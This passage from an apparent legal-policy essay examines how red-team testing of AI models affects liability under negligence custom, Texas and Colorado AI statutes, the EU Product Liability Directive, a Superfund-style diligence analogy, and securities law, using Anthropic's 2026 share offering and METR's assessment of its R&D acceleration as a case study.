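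These sources show what an agency recommended and what some companies promised, not what companies do. To prove a custom, a plaintiff would normally call a witness who knows the industry. A custom among the largest developers should not be difficult to prove, since their own reports describe red teaming before release. A custom among small companies that adapt somebody else's model would be harder to prove, because the largest developers' practices may be weak evidence of what companies that size do.

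If the claim is right, it helps plaintiffs much more than defendants. Suppose every leading developer of medical chatbots tries at least 500 drug prompts in English. A developer that tries none has done less than an industry that may already be too lax, and *Dain Rauscher* makes its position worse. If it tries 520 instead, it has matched the industry, but the family can still argue that the industry should have tested in Spanish.

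Hand's two opinions can be applied together here. If Spanish tests would cost $5,000 and reduce the expected harm by $60,000, then under his formula a prudent developer would run them even if no competitor did. The competitors' practice is still relevant, because if ten capable companies all skip a test, it may be more expensive or less useful than the family's expert believes. But that inference is weaker when the companies don't bear the cost of the harm, since they may have skipped the test because any injury would fall on their users.

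As with Ford's crash tests, test results can hurt a developer that ignores them, even if the testing followed industry custom. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer that disregards its system's warnings is in a weaker position than the tug operator, who only lacked the means to receive warnings.

A developer that skipped red teaming could still win if the tests would not have changed what it did. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand asked what the tugs' masters would have done if they had received the forecast. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter. The master of the *Hooper* said the same, but Hand gave his answer less weight because the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning". A lawyer who asks an engineer what she would have done about a failed test should describe the result as it would have looked before the harm occurred.

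## Statutes that give adversarial testing legal effect

A developer that follows its industry's custom still can't know before a trial whether a jury will think it tested enough. A legislature can remove some of that uncertainty by passing a statute that says what kind of testing counts and what a company gains by doing it. Texas and Colorado have both tried this, though Colorado repealed its statute before any company had used it.

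### Texas's defence for violations found by testing

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, also called the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation of the chapter through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The same protection applies if it discovers the violation through feedback from somebody who believes there is one, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. A company that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework, a condition that does not apply to red teaming.

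The defence applies only to an action under the same section, which only the state's attorney general can bring. The act gives private people no right to sue over a violation, so if the patient in the drug example had died in Texas, the family would sue for negligence or over a defective product. The developer could show the jury its test file but could not plead section 552.105 as a defence.

Even against the attorney general, the defence may be of little use, because most of the act's prohibitions on private companies depend on intent. For example, a company may not deploy a system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm. Testing can show that a chatbot encourages suicide, but not that anybody intended it to. If nobody did, the company has not broken this rule and needs no defence, and if its managers did, they already knew without testing. The defence might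 help a company whose managers did not know that a few of its engineers had deliberately built the system to do this.

One prohibition is less clear. A company may not "intentionally develop or distribute" a system that holds sexual conversations while impersonating a child. A court might read "intentionally" as applying only to developing or distributing the system, not to what the system says. A red team could then discover a violation that nobody had planned, and the company could invoke the defence.

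The defence also does not require the company to fix anything. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent another, the state can't sue. The companies that need the red-team defence in court will therefore mostly be ones that did not fix the problem in time. Read literally, the act excuses them because they found the problem themselves. A judge might resist that reading, since the act tells courts to interpret it broadly to protect people from known and foreseeable risks. The company would answer that Texas did not include the express duty to cure that Colorado had put in its own red-team defence a year earlier. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's summary, *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, also lists self-discovery and the right to cure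 as separate protections.

As a second protection, the act requires courts to presume, unless the state proves otherwise, that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". A company does not have to test anything to benefit from this presumption. It is hard to see what the presumption does, because nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. It appears to be left over from an earlier, broader bill.

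A company that loses must pay $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general may also demand the company's evaluation metrics and the system's known limitations. A company may therefore have to hand over its test results before it knows whether they will help its defence. The attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to open the online complaint system. No court appears to have interpreted the defence yet.

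### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 act dealt with discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending decisions. According to the General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Each could earn a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care by meeting a list of conditions, which red teaming alone would not have satisfied. A developer had to give deployers the documents they needed to assess the system's impact, publish a summary of how it managed the risks, and report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of learning about it. The list for deployers was longer and included a risk-management programme and a yearly review of each system.

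The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave a company a separate affirmative defence if it "discovers and cures a violation" through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or "adversarial testing or red teaming" as NIST uses those terms. The company also had to comply with a recognised framework, such as NIST's together with ISO/IEC 42001, and it had the burden of proof. Both the presumption and the defence applied only when the attorney general sued, and the act expressly left private claims and defences unchanged.

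This defence was harder to qualify for than the Texas one, but it made more sense because a company can breach a duty of reasonable care by accident, and testing can reveal the breach. Testers could submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, find that the system rejects one group more often, and have the engineers correct it before many people are wrongly refused loans. A company that found the problem but didn't fix it would get no protection.

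In 2025 the legislature moved the act's start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 (Arnold & Porter, 2026). On 9 April 2026 xAI challenged the act in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs (2026) call this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the president's executive order of December 2025. Colorado's attorney general then agreed to a pause because the legislature was already working on a replacement. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred enforcement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). He did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

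Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. It contains no duty of reasonable care, no presumption and no red-team defence. Developers must tell deployers about known limitations and risks, notify them of material updates, and keep records for three years, including version identifiers and change logs. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to cure a violation, however it came to light. Complying with the act is no defence to a claim under any other law, and the act expressly preserves product liability claims. Most chatbots that only answer questions fall outside the act if their usage policies forbid using them for these decisions and nobody markets or intends them for that purpose.

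The new act repeals the 2024 act with effect from 1 January 2027 but does not postpone the older act's start on 30 June 2026, so the 2024 defence may technically have existed for six months. However, Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote that the 2024 act would not take effect, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it "never implemented". The question has little practical importance, because a company could plead the defence only if the attorney general sued, and the court's order prevented that.

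As of early December 2026, Colorado is enforcing neither act, and enforcement may not begin on 1 January. According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the attorney general agreed not to enforce any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI need not make until the state has made its rules. The draft rules of October 2026 keep the January date but include a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise is not binding.

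A developer that organised its testing in 2025 to qualify for Colorado's defence can no longer plead that defence, but it still has the records. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to keep using governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, although the frameworks would now serve as evidence in suits under other laws.

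### Laws that require testing without rewarding it

Other legislatures have made developers test their most capable models, or publish what they tested, and have offered no defence in return.

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", including by adversarial testing, and document the tests | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
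| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; with each new model they summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Broadly the same as California, with faster reporting of incidents | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

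Article 55 of the AI Act is the only one of the three that expressly requires adversarial testing. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail. For example, signatories agree to bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified. Until official European standards appear, a developer can rely on the code to show the Commission that it complies with Article 55. Neither the article nor the code protects the developer against a claim by someone its model has injured.

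The California and New York laws would not help the family in the drug example sue either. Both concern catastrophes, which California defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. American courts sometimes treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself, but usually only if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The published reports could still help the family's lawyer, who can read how a developer tests for biological weapons and ask why it took less care with drug doses.

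SB 53 contains one defence that resembles reasonable care. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Test results could supply the reasonable basis, much as a seller's checks can under Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act. The defence covers only liability for the statement, not for any injury the model causes.

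The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's.

### Safe harbours and the bills in Congress

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. The SEC refused to give underwriters one, but legislators have been more receptive to giving one to AI developers.

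California's SB 813 came closest to giving testing legal effect in private lawsuits. An early version would have protected developers against personal-injury claims if a private body had certified their models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a different version on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 now sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. Xinhua's report mentions no protection from lawsuits. The register may still eventually matter to juries, because it would give AI evaluators credentials somewhat like those of accountants, which red-teamers lack.

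In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a federal safe harbour for AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. A developer that published specified documents about its model would have been immune from most suits over a professional's errors in using it. Because the protection depended on disclosure, a developer could have qualified even by publishing poor test results. By contrast, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal right to sue over defective AI products.

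Several drafts from 2026 would override state law:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those on AI development. The draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.
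- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

By contrast, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill in October that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

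An act of Congress could cancel a state statute, but the executive order of December 2025 can't do so by itself, which is why the Justice Department had to go to court in Colorado. The governor of Texas planned for such an act in a signing statement printed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025). He told state agencies to do what is necessary to protect the state's federal funding if federal law prohibits states from enforcing AI rules. Losing the Texas defence would do developers little harm, because they would lose the Texas prohibitions at the same time. It would matter much more whether Congress overrode only state statutes about AI or ordinary negligence claims as well. If it overrode both, the family in the drug example might have no case in which the test file could be used as evidence.

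### Europe's rule on defective software

In the European Union, careful testing does very little to excuse a developer. The revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. The manufacturer is liable for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and some damage to property and data.

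As in American strict product liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers factors such as the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning after release.

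Three provisions make it easier to prove a defect in a complicated product:

- If the claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court must also protect trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused it.
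- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. A red-team record might help it do so, for instance by showing that the model reliably refused the question the claimant says she asked. But a developer that keeps its record secret, perhaps because a lawyer commissioned it, risks having the court presume that the model was defective. A breach of Article 55 might also trigger the second presumption, although the developer would argue that the article is meant to prevent large-scale harm rather than one patient's death.

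The state-of-the-art defence is the closest to a defence of careful testing. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a manufacturer's own ignorance is not a defence. If a developer can still update its model, the relevant knowledge also includes what became available while the model was under its control. Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions.

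If a medical chatbot reveals a lethal dose once in every 200,000 conversations, its developer would have a good defence under American negligence law if it had run the 2,000 test conversations experts thought prudent and found nothing. Under the directive, the court would first ask whether the chatbot is as safe as patients are entitled to expect. Few people expect a medical chatbot to reveal a lethal dose, though the developer could argue that no chatbot is perfect. If the court found a defect, the 2,000 clean conversations would not be a defence. The developer would have to prove that no known method could have found the fault, and a program running a few hundred thousand conversations probably would have found it. The defence narrows further as researchers improve methods for measuring rare failures, such as importance sampling.

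The directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries because they profit from the product and can spread the cost across all their customers, while the patient can do neither. Good testing should reduce injuries, but by this reasoning it does not justify making patients pay for those that still occur.

A developer's best argument may be that a harmful answer is information and that the software delivering it worked as designed. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. This argument would raise the question Judge Conway faced in *Garcia*, which European courts have not yet answered.

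### The inquiry before buying contaminated land

American environmental law has a more developed rule defining diligence. The Superfund law of 1980 can make the owner of contaminated land pay to clean it up even if somebody else polluted it decades earlier. Careful buyers complained, and developers avoided old industrial sites. In 2002 Congress protected buyers who make "all appropriate inquiries" before they acquire the land and who meet several other conditions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out the steps for these inquiries in Part 312 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The right-hand column of the table shows what a similar rule might require a hospital to do before it adopts a chatbot.

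| Element | What the land buyer's inquiry must include | A hospital choosing a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| History | Interviews with past and present owners and occupants; old maps, photographs and similar sources | Ask the developer and its customers what has gone wrong |
| Public records | Government files on the site and nearby land; liens for earlier clean-ups | Search incident databases, lawsuits and published evaluations |
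| Inspection | A visit to the site, and a look at the adjoining properties | Test the version on offer, with the hospital's own settings |
| Warning signs | The buyer's specialist knowledge; a price too low for clean land | Ask pharmacists whether the reported failure rate is believable |
| Professional | A person with set qualifications and experience, who signs a declaration | An accredited tester |
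| Gaps | A list of missing information and a comment on its importance | A list of languages and uses that nobody tested |
| Expiry | Complete within a year before purchase; interviews, inspections, record searches and the declaration within 180 days | Repeat after each material update, or after a fixed period |

The qualified professional is usually a licensed engineer or geologist with three years' relevant experience, but someone with a science degree and five years' experience, or with ten years' experience alone, also qualifies. The buyer can follow a recognised industry standard instead of working directly from the regulation. The rule does not require soil sampling but allows it to fill gaps in the information.

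The 2002 law's most useful feature for AI is that it protects a buyer who finds contamination and buys anyway, provided she takes reasonable steps afterwards to stop leaks and prevent exposure. An older defence protects only a buyer who had no reason to know of the contamination, so she could lose it by searching thoroughly. The 2002 law removes that reason to avoid looking. The later steps matter as much as the inquiry. In *PCS Nitrogen v. Ashley II of Charleston* (2013), the trial judge had accepted the buyer's inquiries before the purchase, but a federal appeals court denied the buyer protection because it had not cleaned out and filled old sumps on the site after buying it.

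### Would a similar rule work for AI?

A legislature could enact the steps in the right-hand column of that table. A hospital that completed them, acted on what it found and repeated the inquiry when the developer changed the model would have a defence, or at least a presumption of reasonable care. Small hospitals would gain most, since a wrong guess about what a jury will want could cost them more than they can pay. The rule would also reduce the incentive not to test, because a hospital that responded to a bad result would keep its protection. A deadline for repeating the inquiry after each update would address the fault in *Nomura*, where the banks lost because they relied on tests of something other than what they sold.

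One objection is that chatbot testing is harder to standardize than land inspection. A site has a finite history, and its chemicals don't depend on how an inspector asks about them, whereas a chatbot's answers can change when the question is in Vietnamese. The EPA can tell buyers to look up old maps and expect that advice to be sound in ten years. A list of required attacks on a chatbot might be out of date in six months, and developers would train their models to pass it. A legislature could require testers to use current methods without listing them, but a jury would then have to decide whether the methods were current, and the rule would lose much of its certainty.

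The land rule's history shows that a checklist does not guarantee careful work. A basic inquiry usually costs a few thousand dollars, and buyers and their lenders often treat it as paperwork for the loan. In 2011 the EPA's inspector general examined 35 inquiry reports from sites with federal grants and found that none contained all the required documentation, even though trained professionals had prepared them under a detailed rule. AI testing has no comparable profession or rule, and the large developers would have the most expertise to offer anyone writing such a rule.

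A protected company also has less reason to do more than the rule requires. If the rule demanded 500 prompts, a hospital would get no extra protection for adding the fifty blood-thinner questions its pharmacists knew were important. A presumption would be safer than a complete defence because the family could rebut it by showing that the checklist missed an obvious danger.

The most important objection is about who gets the protection. Superfund protects the buyer and leaves the polluter liable. The same arrangement for AI would protect the hospital, as the equivalent of the buyer, but not the developer, which created the hazard and knows most about it. Developers want safe harbours for themselves, as the early version of SB 813 would have given them. If a legislature protected both the hospital and the developer after an inquiry that found no problem, the family of a patient who died because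 of a model's rare answer would have nobody to sue. The legislature could avoid this by limiting the defence to deployers that have not altered the model and requiring the developer to carry enough insurance to pay.

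## Safety-testing claims in an AI company's share offering

When an AI developer sells shares to the American public, Section 11 already applies to whatever the registration statement says about its testing, so no new statute is needed to give that testing legal effect. In the largest such sale so far, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, which the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The offering is a useful example because the company discussed AI safety at length in its filings. There is no sign that it told investors anything false.

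### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the SEC, and it filed the public version on 26 October. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also describes a trust that can choose a majority of the board and whose members have expertise in AI safety and other fields.

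Anthropic's 338-page filing contains nine risk warnings about safety, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Six concern the technology itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic cited two voluntary safeguards, its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) interprets the filing as a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but not to slow down unless the whole industry does. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that its views on safety could provoke "political backlash".

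The statements that changed most during the offering concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the first amendment, and Zinner compares all three versions.

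| Date in 2026 | Document | What it contained about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | The acceleration was less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Registration statement | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards |
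| 5 November | METR's assessment and review | Progress was probably about twice as fast as before; the threshold might have been crossed by July |
| 9 November | Report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met it, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build |

The shares began trading on 19 November. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so a buyer can't use it to sue over a sentence from October that Anthropic later replaced. It also doesn't cover the risk report or the report on Mythos 5.2, unless the registration statement incorporates them. A buyer misled by one of those reports would have to sue for securities fraud and prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

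### Facts, opinions and warnings

Anthropic wrote in the filing that its use of AI "has already been accelerating our research and development". That is a statement of fact, true or false whatever the company believed. Before 10 November it had also written, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold". This statement was about the company's decisions, and could be true even if a model had exceeded the threshold. The statement that replaced it is partly fact and partly opinion, because whether Anthropic made a determination is a fact, but whether progress will double is a judgment.

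The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, sold shares in 2005 and told buyers that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares argued that the statement was untrue because the belief was wrong. They did not claim that Omnicare's managers had lied about their belief. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the US Supreme Court, rejected the funds' argument, explaining that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact because it turns out to be mistaken.

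But an opinion can contain a false statement of fact. Kagan imagined a company saying it believes its televisions have the sharpest picture because it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. If there is no such technology, the company has made a false statement.

An opinion can also mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis. A reader of "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company asked a lawyer, and is misled if it didn't or if it knew that the government disagreed. The company does not have to report every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's, and it can avoid misleading readers by explaining how little it checked.

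If a developer writes that it believes its new model is its safest, investors will assume that it tested the new and old models in comparable ways. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published six days before trading began, explains that "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The opinion would mislead if the developer had never run such tests, or had dropped the ones on which the new model did worse.

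Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of AI in the filing. That alone would not support a claim under *Omnicare*. A buyer would have to identify a particular fact about what Anthropic knew or had checked, and show that leaving it out made a particular opinion misleading.

Risk warnings are harder to challenge, because a statement that something may happen is usually true. But a warning can mislead if the event has already happened. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue Google's parent company for fraud because it had warned of the harm that security flaws could cause without disclosing that it had found one in its Google+ network. Anthropic avoided this problem in the first amendment to its filing. In October it had warned only that it might notice an acceleration too late, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

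A federal statute protects some forecasts if companies attach meaningful warnings to them, but it excludes initial public offerings. An older doctrine developed by judges can still protect a forecast that comes with specific warnings, and it might cover Anthropic's expectations about future models.

### Two sentences about the drug chatbot

Suppose the developer of the drug chatbot sells 10 million shares at $20 each in November. Its registration statement includes these sentences:

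- "Independent pharmacists tested our current chatbot with 520 questions about dangerous drug mixtures and received no harmful answer."
- "We believe our safeguards work as well in Spanish as in English."

The developer's test record shows that two of the three testers were employees. The tests took place in May, and engineers retrained the model in October. The company launched a Spanish version in September without testing it, although one of the pharmacists had asked for Spanish tests in the spring. In January a newspaper reports all this, and the shares fall to $12.

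The first sentence contains two false statements of fact. If they are material, the developer is liable, and its careful work in May is no defence because an issuer has no due diligence defence. The developer could argue that investors would not have cared who employed the pharmacists, but that would be difficult if hospitals were choosing the chatbot because outsiders had tested it.

The second sentence is an opinion that the managers may have sincerely held, but it probably misleads anyway, because investors would assume that somebody had tried the chatbot in Spanish. The pharmacist's request, like the junior lawyer's doubts, might not matter by itself, but it would help show that the company knew about the gap. The developer could have avoided the problem by adding that it had not yet tested the Spanish version.

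A buyer who paid $20 and still held her shares when she sued could claim $8 a share if they were then worth $12. If the developer proved that weak sales had caused $5 of the fall, she would recover $3. In an offering the size of Anthropic's, each dollar of recoverable loss per share would mean up to $980 million in damages. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares stood about 45 per cent above the offer price on 4 December, so at that price a buyer who had paid $83 would have had no loss to recover.

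### What the underwriters would have to check

The banks that sold the chatbot developer's shares would need a due diligence defence. They could prepare it by dividing each sentence in the offering document into claims and checking each claim separately.

| Claim | What to read | Whom to question |
|---|---|---|
| The testers were independent | Contracts and payroll records | The outside contractor |
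| They tested the current chatbot | The file codes for the tested and released versions; the change log | The engineer who approves releases |
| None of the 520 answers was harmful | The scoring rule, a sample of the answers, and the list of all runs, including abandoned ones | The pharmacists who scored them |
| The safeguards work in Spanish | The record's list of what nobody tested | The pharmacist who asked for Spanish tests; a hospital that uses the Spanish version |

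The bankers should speak to these people without the head of safety answering for them. They should also repeat the version check on the day the registration statement takes effect, or they would miss the October retraining. Bankers who spent an hour with the payroll and the change log would find both errors in the first sentence, so a bank that skipped these checks would look much like the underwriters in *BarChris*, who never read the contracts.

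The bank can find both errors by reading the company's test results, so it doesn't need to hire its own testers. The company has no results for its claim about Spanish. The bank could pay a Spanish-speaking pharmacist to ask the chatbot the 520 questions, or it could insist that the company delete the claim, which costs nothing. Underwriters have to check that the registration statement is accurate, not that the product is safe, so the amount of testing they need depends on how much the company claims.

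If the company insisted on a broad claim, such as that its models resist misuse better than any competitor's, a prudent bank would probably want outside testers to check it. In a large offering, cost would be a poor excuse for not hiring them. The most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost less than a thousandth of one per cent of what investors paid for Anthropic's shares. The more than five months between Anthropic's confidential draft and the sale also left time for one.

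Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" on 6 October. The goal was an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic compared an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological-weapons safeguards between April and September. If a registration statement repeated that claim, the underwriters should read the comparison and ask who decided which findings were more substantial. They should also ask about chemical weapons, which the original goal covered too, though Anthropic may have simple answers to both questions.

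Underwriters' files normally stay confidential unless somebody sues, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic's 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, read or whom they questioned.

### METR's criticism as a red flag

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November, three days after the first amendment. For the larger one, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge for the work.

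METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One index of benchmark scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

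The second document was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

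The public wording was consistent with the figure of 1.97, which is less than 2, but METR objected to the impression it left. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. But if a company repeated such wording as an opinion in its registration statement while an internal version contained more doubt, a buyer could argue under *Omnicare* that omitting the doubt changed what the opinion conveyed.

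METR's review gave underwriters a reason to investigate anything in the registration statement that relied on the same estimates. A prudent bank would have asked for the private risk report, questioned METR's staff and asked Anthropic what had changed since August. It could not safely have assumed that investors had already read the criticism, because Judge Cote rejected a similar argument in *WorldCom*.

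Reading METR's published assessment would not have been enough for the underwriters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker one for keeping it from a bank that has promised secrecy. If Anthropic still worried about a bank that also works for its competitors, an outside specialist bound to confidentiality could read the evidence for the underwriters.

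An earlier warning that was easier to find came in May, when METR (2026) judged the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported it. An underwriter who knew this would have wanted to see the raw answers to any later survey.

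Anthropic's second amendment came five days after METR's publications. Anthropic based its determination on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its existing ones, so it was not conceding that the August report had been wrong. It also said it was still assessing the data. The first amendment came before METR's publications, so they can't explain it, though METR's staff had been working inside the company since August.

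Cotra (2026) had argued on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence. Zinner criticizes Anthropic for not identifying the future models in the second amendment or disclosing how much acceleration it expected from them. An underwriter could ask for those forecasts and would have had nine days to study them before trading began.

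### Could METR have been the expert?

The underwriters could have used the reliance defence for METR's assessment only if the registration statement had quoted it as an expert's report, with METR's written consent. Otherwise the assessment was only evidence for the underwriters to weigh, however thorough it was.

Consent alone would not have brought a METR researcher under Section 11, which covers accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority" to a statement. She might argue that she is an engineer, or that the list is open to new professions. But her profession lacks the licences and agreed standards that accountants have, so a court would have little basis for inferring that authority.

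The terms of the work also matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but an auditor whose client could veto publication would have trouble claiming independence. The eleven-week assessment was much closer to an audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he leads, has committed to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's.

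Evaluators may refuse consent even if a court would accept them as experts. Credit-rating agencies did so in 2010, after Congress removed a rule that had let issuers quote ratings without the agencies' consent. They refused because consenting would have exposed them to liability under Section 11. Sales of some asset-backed securities then stopped because SEC rules required issuers to disclose the ratings. Within days, the SEC's staff let issuers omit the ratings. A rule that required AI companies to include an outside safety report in their registration statements could stop share offerings in the same way if evaluators were liable for every error.

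### Suits and SEC actions over AI claims

Investors and the SEC have brought cases over AI claims, mostly about what a product could do or whether a company used AI at all. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, when people had to help with most orders. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no penalty.

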